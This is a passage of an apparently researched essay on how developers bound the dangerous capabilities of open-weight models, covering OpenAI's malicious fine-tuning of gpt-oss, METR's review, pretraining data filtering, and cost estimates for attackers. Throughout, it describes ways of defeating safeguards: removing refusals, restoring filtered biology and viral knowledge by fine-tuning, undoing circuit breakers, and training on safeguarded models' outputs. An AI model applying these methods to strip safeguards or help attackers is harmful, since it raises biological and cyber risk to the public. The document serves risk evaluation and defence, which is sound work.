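The gap of three to five points applies to the tests on human pathogens, molecular biology and rare expert knowledge. The gap was reversed on the virology test, where OpenAI reports 36.4% for gpt-oss with browsing and biology training and 44.8% for the Perplexity product. gpt-oss with only its refusals removed scored 42.2%, so the most heavily trained version was the weakest of the three that OpenAI tested. The test had only 101 questions, which gives a margin of error of nine or ten points either way, so the drop may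 be chance. But an attacker interested in viruses could use whichever version worked best, so an estimate of the worst case should take the highest score that any version achieved on each test.

SecureBio also set practical design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. OpenAI reports that in this wider assessment, fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which had not been fine-tuned, but remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

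The researchers also tried using more computing power per question. They gave each multiple-choice question to many copies of the model and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the scores.

### Training for hacking

The researchers trained gpt-oss in hacking with 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to retrieve hidden text. These were at high-school, collegiate and unclassified levels, and the researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model worked at a command line with standard security tools and could browse the web. The researchers used o3 to list websites that published solutions, blocked those sites, and saw no cheating.

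A model's score is the share of those challenges it solves at least once in 12 attempts. Training raised the score slightly, by less than the margin of error. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges. One imitated an online shop, where the attacker had to move between several machines and combine several flaws, and the other four were easier. Every model scored 0% without help. OpenAI implies in the paper that hints allowed some successes, but reports in the model card that no model solved any range even with hints. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss for the paper and the released version for the card, which may explain the difference.

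The researchers ran 30 trials for each evaluation. By the rule of three, 30 failures on one range would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 10% per attempt. This uncertainty probably matters less here than it would for a model that often came close, because o3 could not solve these ranges either.

OpenAI gives a plausible explanation for why biology scores rose while hacking scores barely moved. The two changes that helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding a browser, barely helped in hacking. gpt-oss had no hacking refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try to use the browser in 74% of its hacking attempts, and it found useful information by browsing in only 4%.

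The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, guessed when it should have kept working, and dropped promising approaches too early. These failures had little to do with security knowledge. Because the model had already been trained extensively on long tasks before the experiment, the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred security puzzles didn't fix these habits.

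OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, both in the original wording and after gpt-oss had rephrased them. In another method, the model proposed several possible next steps and chose the best one. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

An attacker might instead retry each challenge many times. The researchers fitted a curve to the model's results and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The curve adapts the usual formula for repeated attempts:

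pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges solved within *k* attempts, *p* is the success rate per attempt, and *α* adjusts for attempts that resemble one another. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones.

OpenAI calls this a naive estimate. The formula approaches 100% as *k* grows, so it assumes the model would eventually solve every challenge given enough attempts. If some challenges are beyond the model, the true number is higher than 367, or no number of attempts would be enough. But an attacker who changed the prompt after each failure might need fewer attempts. The researchers thought hundreds of attempts would be feasible for a well-funded group working offline, such as one searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. On a live system, needing so many attempts would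 probably deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden.

Later work suggests that training data was one limit on the hacking result. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes research in which artificially generated practice runs improved agents on several capture-the-flag benchmarks. In September 2026, *Feyospace-v1* (Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effort, in which a seven-person independent team trained open-weight models to leading hacking ability. The team used 164,269 recorded runs, keeping only those it had checked worked. Its method included a cheaper way to get such runs from stronger models.

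Li and colleagues worked a year later, so their success does not prove that gpt-oss could have improved as much, but it shows that a small group can assemble far more training material than OpenAI used. OpenAI's result is therefore better evidence about the effect of training on 264 puzzles than about fine-tuning for hacking in general.

### From "below o3" to "below High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The main evidence for this is that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored lower than o3, which the company had already judged to be below High.

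In biology, o3 was not far below the High threshold. When o3 came out in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In June, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It first treated a model as High on 17 July, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss.

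That model was ChatGPT agent, a closed system that can browse and act online. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the High threshold. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, because it was somewhat better than predecessors that were already close. SecureBio found ChatGPT agent roughly level with o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, on tasks that did not require gathering many sources, and better on tasks that did. So the difference in capability between the two models was small, even though OpenAI treated only one of them as High.

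The ChatGPT agent decision also makes the expert baselines harder to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that reviewed OpenAI's method, observed that o3 had beaten experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which made that test seem especially important. Fine-tuned gpt-oss fell well short of the experts on ProtocolQA, but ChatGPT agent also scored below the median expert, and OpenAI treated it as High anyway. Scoring below experts on ProtocolQA therefore cannot be enough to place a model below High.

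The gaps between fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 on ProtocolQA (11 points) and TroubleshootingBench are better evidence. If o3 was below High, and if these tests capture the skills a novice lacks, gpt-oss was probably below High too. But OpenAI could have been more cautious about o3's status. It gave ChatGPT agent extra safeguards when the evidence was unclear, but it could not add safeguards to downloaded copies of gpt-oss if its judgement proved wrong.

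The margin was wider in hacking. OpenAI found that o3 could not complete the ranges unless it was given part of the solution as code. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, gave o3 four hard challenges, none of which it solved, and concluded that the model would offer only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. A better attack on gpt-oss in mid-2025 could have raised its score by several points and still left it well below High.

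The biology and hacking tests had opposite weaknesses. OpenAI's training clearly improved the model's performance in biology, but the result was close to a threshold whose position is uncertain. The hacking result was far from the threshold, but the training had improved the model so little that the test provided almost no evidence of how much a better-prepared attacker could gain.

OpenAI lists several reasons its test may have underestimated what gpt-oss can do. The training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolding was basic, while other researchers had improved results by having one agent delegate work to other agents. An attacker could also use specialist software or combine gpt-oss with other models.

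The researchers also did not try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had kept out of gpt-oss. Before the original training, the company filtered out hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, and cut several general biology datasets by about half. To test whether these cuts mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. With o4-mini's refusals also removed, the two models did about equally well on biology.

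OpenAI takes this to suggest that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is a reasonable guess about the ordinary biology data, since halving it seems to have reduced the model's performance only slightly. It is less convincing for the hazardous documents, because most of the tests used harmless questions, which a model might answer equally well without having seen those documents. The researchers acknowledge that putting them back could produce further gains, and an attacker with a seven-figure budget could afford to try.

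In the model card, OpenAI says its biology tests are designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but it calls its hacking results likely lower bounds. The second description is more accurate for both sets of results.

### Comparing a trained model with untrained rivals

OpenAI's second conclusion was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with open-weight models. To reach it, OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned to be as capable as it could make it with rivals that it had not fine-tuned. This biases the comparison toward overstating what gpt-oss added.

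Suppose the researchers measure gpt-oss's capability at *t*, but a perfect attack would have reached *a*. For the rival model, the corresponding figures are *t*′ and *a*′. The true advance over the rival is *a* − *a*′, but the researchers observe *t* − *t*′. The rival's elicitation gap, *a*′ − *t*′, adds to the observed advance, and gpt-oss's own gap, *a* − *t*, subtracts from it. The comparison therefore exaggerates the advance whenever the rival's gap is larger than gpt-oss's.

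On ProtocolQA, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 28% and DeepSeek R1-0528 about 24%, an apparent advance of four points. If the same training would have raised DeepSeek to 27%, the real advance was one point, or six points if a better attack could also have raised gpt-oss to 33%.

Since OpenAI put much more work into gpt-oss than into its rivals, the rivals probably had the larger gaps. The comparison would then overstate the risk that gpt-oss adds, which makes a finding of little added risk more secure than if OpenAI had neglected its own model. The same reasoning cannot support the claim that gpt-oss is below High, because that claim depends only on *a* and not on the capabilities of rivals such as DeepSeek.

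gpt-oss advanced the frontier for open models on one test, TroubleshootingBench. Both the original and the fine-tuned versions beat all three rivals by more than the margin of error, although the original had no more special preparation than the rivals. The scores fit OpenAI's conclusion that no single open model was consistently best in biology.

The comparison also changed during the tests. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other companies released them. Kimi K2 scored 74.6% on tacit knowledge, nearly matching fine-tuned gpt-oss, whereas DeepSeek trailed by seven points. Two releases within a few weeks thus strengthened the case that gpt-oss adds little risk.

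In the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, OpenAI ends with this narrower claim about marginal risk, that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method before release. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between a draft of the paper and the published version. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

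METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve elicitation or evaluations, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. At first, METR saw no results for gpt-oss, because the draft and transcripts OpenAI shared were based on malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini.

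Even so, the review improved the study. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI fixed problems in an earlier version that had made models look better than they were. The planted-error protocols were OpenAI's response to another recommendation, to train on data more like ProtocolQA.

METR made 17 recommendations and reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine. METR's own table adds up to eight:

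| Type of recommendation | High-urgency items implemented | All items implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR classed the remaining high-urgency item as partially addressed, which may account for the difference of one. In the model card, OpenAI combines the recommendations from all outside reviewers and reports adopting 11 of 22, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers called urgent. It declined, for example, to choose among several candidate answers in every evaluation, expecting limited gains.

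The unresolved item was the most important one for checking the verdict. METR had asked for clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose what they were, why it chose them, or how it registered them.

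Outsiders therefore know the testers' best score, *t*, but not the danger threshold, *h*, so they can't calculate how much room the test left for a better attack. If High began at 30% on ProtocolQA, fine-tuned gpt-oss at 28% would be uncomfortably close, whereas a threshold of 54% would leave a wide margin. Publishing the thresholds would let other researchers debate them and see whether they changed between releases, though it would not prove them right.

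METR also identified an actor that the threat model excluded. A biotechnology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which people with few skills could then download. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case. The case weakens the assumption that an attacker's budget limits how capable a model they can use.

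### The yardstick after 2025

These results describe the models of mid-2025. o3 was close to the best model available then, but it is now far behind both the best closed models and the leading open-weight models. It would be unremarkable for a new model to score below o3 today, and scoring above it would not show whether the model was slightly or vastly more capable.

The hacking results have become outdated fastest. No model in OpenAI's study could complete even an easy cyber range without help. Within a year, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed AISI's range "The Last Ones", though the two results aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests.

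A developer could repeat malicious fine-tuning on a 2026 model, but would need a different standard of comparison. OpenAI could use o3 because o3 was a strong model that it had judged to be below High. Once OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, finding that an open-weight model was weaker than its best closed model no longer implied that the open model was below the threshold. OpenAI wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High, and that developers would then need ways to stop people from training models for certain tasks, along with stronger defences in society.

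## Abilities the model never learned

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data, but its tests could not show how much this would hinder an attacker. Other researchers have studied the question by training similar models with and without such material, then trying to teach it to the filtered models.

### Three causes of the same low score

A model can score 5% on a set of dangerous questions because it refuses to answer, because later training suppressed what it knew, or because it never learned the answers. The safety-gap, password-locking and unlearning experiments showed that training on fairly few examples can often end refusals or restore suppressed knowledge. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model.

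Evaluations could bound a model's risk most firmly by showing that it never learned a dangerous ability. No prompt or change to the weights can draw out a fact that the model never encountered and cannot work out. Testers would then worry less about unknown ways to reveal hidden abilities and more about how much an attacker has the resources to teach the model.

Fine-tuning can help show whether an ability is absent or only suppressed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed medical content, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then fine-tuned on medical text both these models and others that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning. The unlearned models improved almost at once, while the filtered ones improved gradually.

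The size of the difference depended on how the training data was filtered. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on data with individual medical words removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with one trained on unfiltered data. When the filter removed whole documents instead, the model needed 1.5 times as many.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on larger models and a more dangerous subject. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data, and for the others they removed biology documents that might help someone create a biological threat.

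To find these documents, they had another model list key terms from 24,453 texts that accompany the biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge used in the safety-gap experiments. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final stage. Their weak filter also deleted every flagged document in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

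The researchers measured biological knowledge with two versions of the WMDP questions, a multiple-choice version and a fill-in version that made it harder to guess answers from superficial cues in the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the fill-in version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit-broken models scored lower still. Tests of language, common sense and academic subjects other than biology showed no loss of general ability.

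O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the original training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on biological threats. This is a further sign that the knowledge was missing from those models rather than hidden.

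These models were weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, only twice the score expected from guessing, so the filter had fairly little knowledge to keep out. They also did not train the models to follow instructions.

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, gives a figure of about $200, which is closer to the cost of all four runs in the experiment.

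O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but they expect data to be the harder part. The WMDP questions and their accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and those are fairly harmless substitutes for the material an attacker would want. An attacker who had to assemble a comparable collection could spend a thousand times as much on it as on computing.

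### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues had a model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models had never learned the facts and did poorly on the questions alone, but they did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

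Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts. This protection failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, as did every other defence they tried.

This test may overstate how much a filtered model would help an attacker. The researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so anyone who had found the right abstract would barely have needed the model. Using a dozen partly relevant papers to fix a failed experiment would be much harder, and the test did not cover it.

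A more capable model might manage that kind of work, and it could also find the papers. In OpenAI's study, adding a browser was one of the two changes that most improved gpt-oss's biology scores. Testers who want to use filtering as evidence of a ceiling on capability therefore have to test the model with search tools and relevant documents. Otherwise, their result applies only to what the model remembers.

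### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers of biological models have also relied on filtering. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, so that the model would not help people design dangerous viruses. Three studies restored some of the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version.

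*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) trained the model on viruses that infect humans and tested it on others. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests of how well models predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of infection. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) examined whether an AI coding agent could help someone with no background in biology repeat the first study.

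Several of the results are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next letter of a sequence. Lower is better, and guessing at random among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. An H100-hour is one hour on a single Nvidia H100 processor.

| Study | Data added | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | 110 viral genomes | No figure given | Median perplexity on 12 unseen viruses fell from 3.83 to 3.55 |
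| Wei, Che and colleagues | Close relatives of the test virus | 0.72 H100-hours | Perplexity on the unseen species fell to the level of harmless DNA like that in the original training |
| Wei, Che and colleagues | Sequences from many viral species | 28.9 H100-hours | Correlation with measured effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164 |
| Righetti and colleagues | A collection similar to Black's | About $760 | Median perplexity on unseen viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which was not statistically significant |

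Recovery took few resources but was only partial. Black and colleagues also trained a control version on viruses that infect bacteria, which scored 3.73 on the unseen human viruses. The remaining difference between 3.73 and 3.55 was not statistically significant. On a test of which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, their model scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5 and a specialised public tool scores 0.8.

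In BioRiskEval, the training carried over better between more closely related viruses. Training on some species quickly helped with another species of the same genus. Across genera, 1,000 training steps lowered average perplexity by about 20% in one viral family, but 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement in another. An attacker may therefore need data on fairly close relatives of a virus, but not on the virus itself.

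BioRiskEval also raised the possibility that Evo 2 already had some of the knowledge before fine-tuning. Without changing Evo 2's weights, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict the effects of mutations from Evo 2's internal activations. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.159, about the same as Evo 2 achieved after 28.9 H100-hours of fine-tuning. Evo 2 may have learned general patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses.

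But the statistical model had learned from thousands of measured mutations. When the researchers built the same kind of model on a Llama language model not trained on DNA sequences, it reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's correlation. Much of the 0.159 could therefore have come from the added measurements rather than Evo 2.

Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with the fine-tuned versions, so these studies cannot measure what share of the lost ability fine-tuning restored. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own protein models, with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral tasks and had little effect on most others. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model.

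An attacker could teach the model part of the missing ability without the removed data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of viral measurements.

These findings don't make Evo 2 a practical weapon. The studies measured prediction, not the design of a working virus. Wei, Che and colleagues judge its abilities still too limited to exploit easily, and Righetti and colleagues note that other public models already outperform it on some relevant tasks. Filtering also disadvantages legitimate users, since the same knowledge could help with vaccine design, as Black and colleagues point out.

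Undoing filtering also requires less and less expertise. An AI engineer who had never worked in biology repeated the work for Righetti and colleagues in a weekend, using a coding agent that never refused. The engineer also had training code that was unavailable to Black's team, which made the job easier, so the comparison does not show how much time the agent saved. Righetti and colleagues conclude that policymakers should protect new datasets on dangerous pathogens instead of relying on fine-tuning being difficult.

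The computing to undo the filter cost less than $100 both in *Deep Ignorance*, which studied language models, and in the protein study, so the two results are less opposed than they may seem. The larger difference is in how easy the data are to get. Viral sequences are mostly public, while a good collection of written expertise on biological threats may take specialists to assemble.

### Facts and skills

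Filtering is most promising for knowledge that comes from a small number of recognisable documents. Thinking Machines, which publishes the open-weight Inkling models, gives biology as an example in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). It argues that much dangerous biology rests on particular experimental findings, such as which conditions and reagents work. A model would normally learn these from specific texts, so a developer might be able to leave those texts out of training without harming ordinary use.

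Thinking Machines presents this as a hypothesis and an open research question, and does not claim to have achieved it with its own models. It says the idea could fail if a capable model can work out the missing facts by general reasoning, or if dangerous knowledge is too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge.

The evidence so far is mildly reassuring about the first of these. If larger models were good at filling the gaps, filtering should become less effective with size, but several groups have found that it becomes more effective. Rathi and Radford's largest model, trained with the word-level filter, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening up to 5 billion parameters.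 The leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger and can reason at length, so the trend may not hold for them.

Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming. To attack a program, a model has to read code, predict what it will do, run commands and learn from errors. Developers train these skills deliberately because programmers need them. A filter could remove tutorials on writing exploits from the training data, but a strong programming model would still have most of what it needs to attack software, and it could look up many details of known vulnerabilities online.

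OpenAI's test of gpt-oss supports this view, because the model's failures at hacking were due more to poor working habits than to missing security knowledge. Training that fixed these habits for ordinary software work would probably also make the model better at hacking, even if the training data contained no hacking.

Training a model on some tasks can also improve its skill at others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a long stretch of reinforcement learning in which Beam, a model from the company Reflection, had no search or browsing tasks. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, still rose from 50.1 to 57.9. The experiment was not about hacking, but it shows why a developer cannot assume that a model lacks a skill just because nobody trained it on that skill.

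Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed, along with virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their cybersecurity data were research papers, and they measured how well the models predicted such papers, not whether the models could break into a network. They warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

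Filtering also requires the developer to find the dangerous documents. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data and treated the rest as harmless, the filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. Evaluators would therefore need to know how many dangerous documents a filter missed as well as how many it removed.

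### Measuring the cost of reaching a danger level

A low score on a filtered model says little unless the evaluator also knows what it would take to raise it. The useful quantity is the smallest budget *B* with which an attacker can reach the danger threshold *h*:

*C*(*h*) = the smallest *B* for which *a*(*B*) ≥ *h*

If every attacker in the threat model has a budget below *C*(*h*), none of them can reach *h*. This restates the conditional bound in terms of cost. The budget has to include data and skilled labour as well as computing.

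To estimate how much data a model needs to learn a missing ability, testers can fine-tune it on increasing amounts of relevant data and record its best score at each amount. The following invented figures show three models with the same score before fine-tuning.

| Training examples supplied | Model that refuses | Model with suppressed knowledge | Model that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
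| 100 | 65% | 30% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 60% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 66% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 69% | 60% |

If 50% is the danger level, 100 fine-tuning examples are enough for the model that refuses and 1,000 for the model with suppressed knowledge. The model that never learned the subject needs between 100,000 and a million. All three would have scored 5% on a single test before fine-tuning.

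Maiwald and colleagues measured something close to this for their protein models. The table gives the cost of the computing needed for a filtered model to match an unfiltered one of the same size. For the smaller models, the dollar figures are the reported amounts of computing converted at the researchers' own rate.

| Parameters | Predicting viral protein sequences | Predicting effects of viral mutations |
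|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | no significant loss to recover |
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | no significant loss to recover |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The forum post on tamper resistance suggests a formula for extending such figures to larger models:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*N*/*N*₀)^*k*

Here *C*₀ is the known cost for a model with *N*₀ parameters, *N* is the size of the new model, and *k* describes how fast the cost grows with size. The sequence-prediction figures imply a *k* of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. Recovery in a 300-billion-parameter model would cost about $5,000 to $8,000 with a *k* of 1, and about $50,000 to $80,000 with a *k* of 1.5. Both ranges are far below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

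That is a long way to extrapolate from one family of models, each trained only once. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while in the protein models the share grew with size. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more original training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. Whatever the true rate of growth, an attacker would never need to spend more on undoing a filter than on training an equally capable model from scratch.

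The cheapest attack that testers find is an upper bound on what an attacker must spend, so measured costs tend to be too high, whereas measured scores tend to be too low. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of fine-tuning and think cheaper attacks are plausible. A reported recovery cost of $80 therefore means $80 or less, for someone who already has the data.

Evaluators should describe the training data an attack needs as carefully as they report its cost. For each danger level, they could report the cheapest successful attack, how many examples it used, how closely those examples resembled the test, and whether an attacker could download them or would need experts to write them. They should repeat the measurement with search tools on, because a model that needs a million training examples to learn a subject may need only one good document to answer a question about it.

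## For which attackers, and for how long, an estimate holds

Some attackers can easily afford a $50,000 attack, while others can't afford it at all. The conditional bound *a*(*B*, *T*) < *h* is therefore definite only once the developer states *B*, what the attacker can spend, and *T*, the date until which the bound should hold. Both are hard to determine for a model that anyone can download, because attackers can share their work and keep improving it.

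### Describing the attacker

Developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should write these assumptions down before testing. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang divides each attribute into tiers based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

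Separate attributes are useful because few attackers are equally strong at everything. A virologist may know how to grow a virus but not how to fine-tune a model. The AI engineer who restored some of Evo 2's missing knowledge in a weekend had the opposite profile. A single scale from novice to expert would put both somewhere in the middle and hide what each lacks.

A developer can combine the attributes into profiles and ask what testers would have to do to match each one. The four profiles below are invented examples with rough figures.

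| Attacker | Skill and knowledge | Organisation and equipment | Money and time | What testers must at least do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Can run a downloaded model, but has no specialist knowledge | Works alone on a home computer or rented server | Hundreds of dollars, days | Remove refusals and prompt the model with good tools |
| Skilled individual | Can fine-tune a model, or knows the dangerous field | Rents a few processors | Thousands of dollars, months | Fine-tune on public data and build better scaffolding |
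| Funded group | Has specialists in both AI and the dangerous field | Has its own training system and a laboratory or attack servers | About a million dollars, a year or more | Fine-tune at length on specialist data |
| Organisation with a developer's resources | Could build a comparable model itself | Has data centres and large laboratories | Tens of millions of dollars, years | More than a few weeks of testing can cover |

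OpenAI's attacker with a seven-figure budget belongs in the third row. A developer that only sends prompts to the released version has not matched even the attacker in the first row, because ordinary users can download versions that don't refuse.

A claim can hold for one kind of attacker and fail for another. Zhang cites Anthropic's February 2026 statement about Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. Even after extensive tests, the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

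Zhang compares writing down the attacker's profile in advance to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial, which stop them from picking whichever analysis gives the best result. A developer could cheat in a similar way by choosing the attacker after seeing the scores. If fine-tuning pushed a model over the danger threshold, the developer could decide to consider only attackers who cannot fine-tune, and the ceiling would appear to hold.

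Zhang does not try to say how much risk is acceptable, so a developer using the taxonomy could describe its attacker precisely and still set the threshold too high. The developer could also leave out someone important. METR thought OpenAI had left out the biotechnology start-up that retrains a model for legitimate reasons and publishes the result.

### How a modified model reaches weaker attackers

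The start-up is a problem because one actor in the table can change what another can do. Suppose an amateur can get a model to score 20%, a skilled group can get it to score 60%, and the danger threshold is 50%. A ceiling below the threshold holds for the amateur only until the group publishes its version, because the amateur can then download a model that scores 60%.

This has already happened with refusals. For *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) needed versions of four open-weight models that would never refuse a request. Other people had already put suitable versions on Hugging Face, so the researchers did not have to remove the refusals themselves.

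An upper bound on what amateurs can do with a model therefore depends on the strongest group willing to share its work. A government that trains a model for espionage has good reasons to keep it secret, and a criminal gang may prefer to sell access. Hobbyists, academics and companies are more likely to publish, and most of them mean no harm.

The number of capable groups also matters. If 100 groups could each make a dangerous modification, and each had a 1% chance per year of publishing it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did so within one year and a 95% chance within three. These figures assume that the groups decide independently. A developer who relies on nobody publishing the modification therefore needs there to be few capable groups. That is more plausible if the modification takes rare data and a million dollars than if it takes 50 examples.

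An amateur who downloads a modified model benefits from the skill and data that went into its training, but lacks a funded group's laboratory, organisation and patience to work for years. In biology, lacking these may still stop most people. It is less of an obstacle in hacking, where an attacker needs little beyond computers and can buy much of the rest.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes several classes of attacker, including state-linked ones, that draw on the same criminal economy. Traders in that economy sell payment services, ready-made attack tools and access to networks they have already broken into. Saxe expects privately run AI agents to help with many of these tasks at once. If so, a criminal who cannot use the model well may still benefit by buying from someone who can.

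### How an estimate ages

Even if the developer has described every relevant attacker correctly, *a*(*B*, *T*) can rise after the release while the weights stay the same. The simplest cause is falling cost. Let *C*₀ be the cost, on release day, of the cheapest attack that reaches *h*, and suppose this cost halves every *τ* years. An attacker with a budget of *B* can then afford it after

*T* = *τ* × log₂(*C*₀/*B*)

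An attack that costs eight times the attacker's budget becomes affordable after its cost halves three times. That takes three years if the cost halves every year, and 18 months if it halves every six months. Since testers tend to overestimate *C*₀, they will tend to overestimate *T* too.

Better training software also lowers an attacker's costs, because it lets the same computers do more. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, Z.ai reported that system-level improvements had made its reinforcement learning more than 2.3 times as fast for GLM-5.3. With equally efficient software, an attacker could do training that previously cost $1 million for about $435,000 at the same hardware prices. Z.ai's training framework, slime, is open source, so others may be able to copy at least some of the improvements.

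Attackers can also train an older open-weight model on the output of newer closed models. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained an open-weight model on a safeguarded closed model's harmless answers. In a hazardous area of chemistry, this closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted closed model. The effect was larger when the closed model used for training was more capable.

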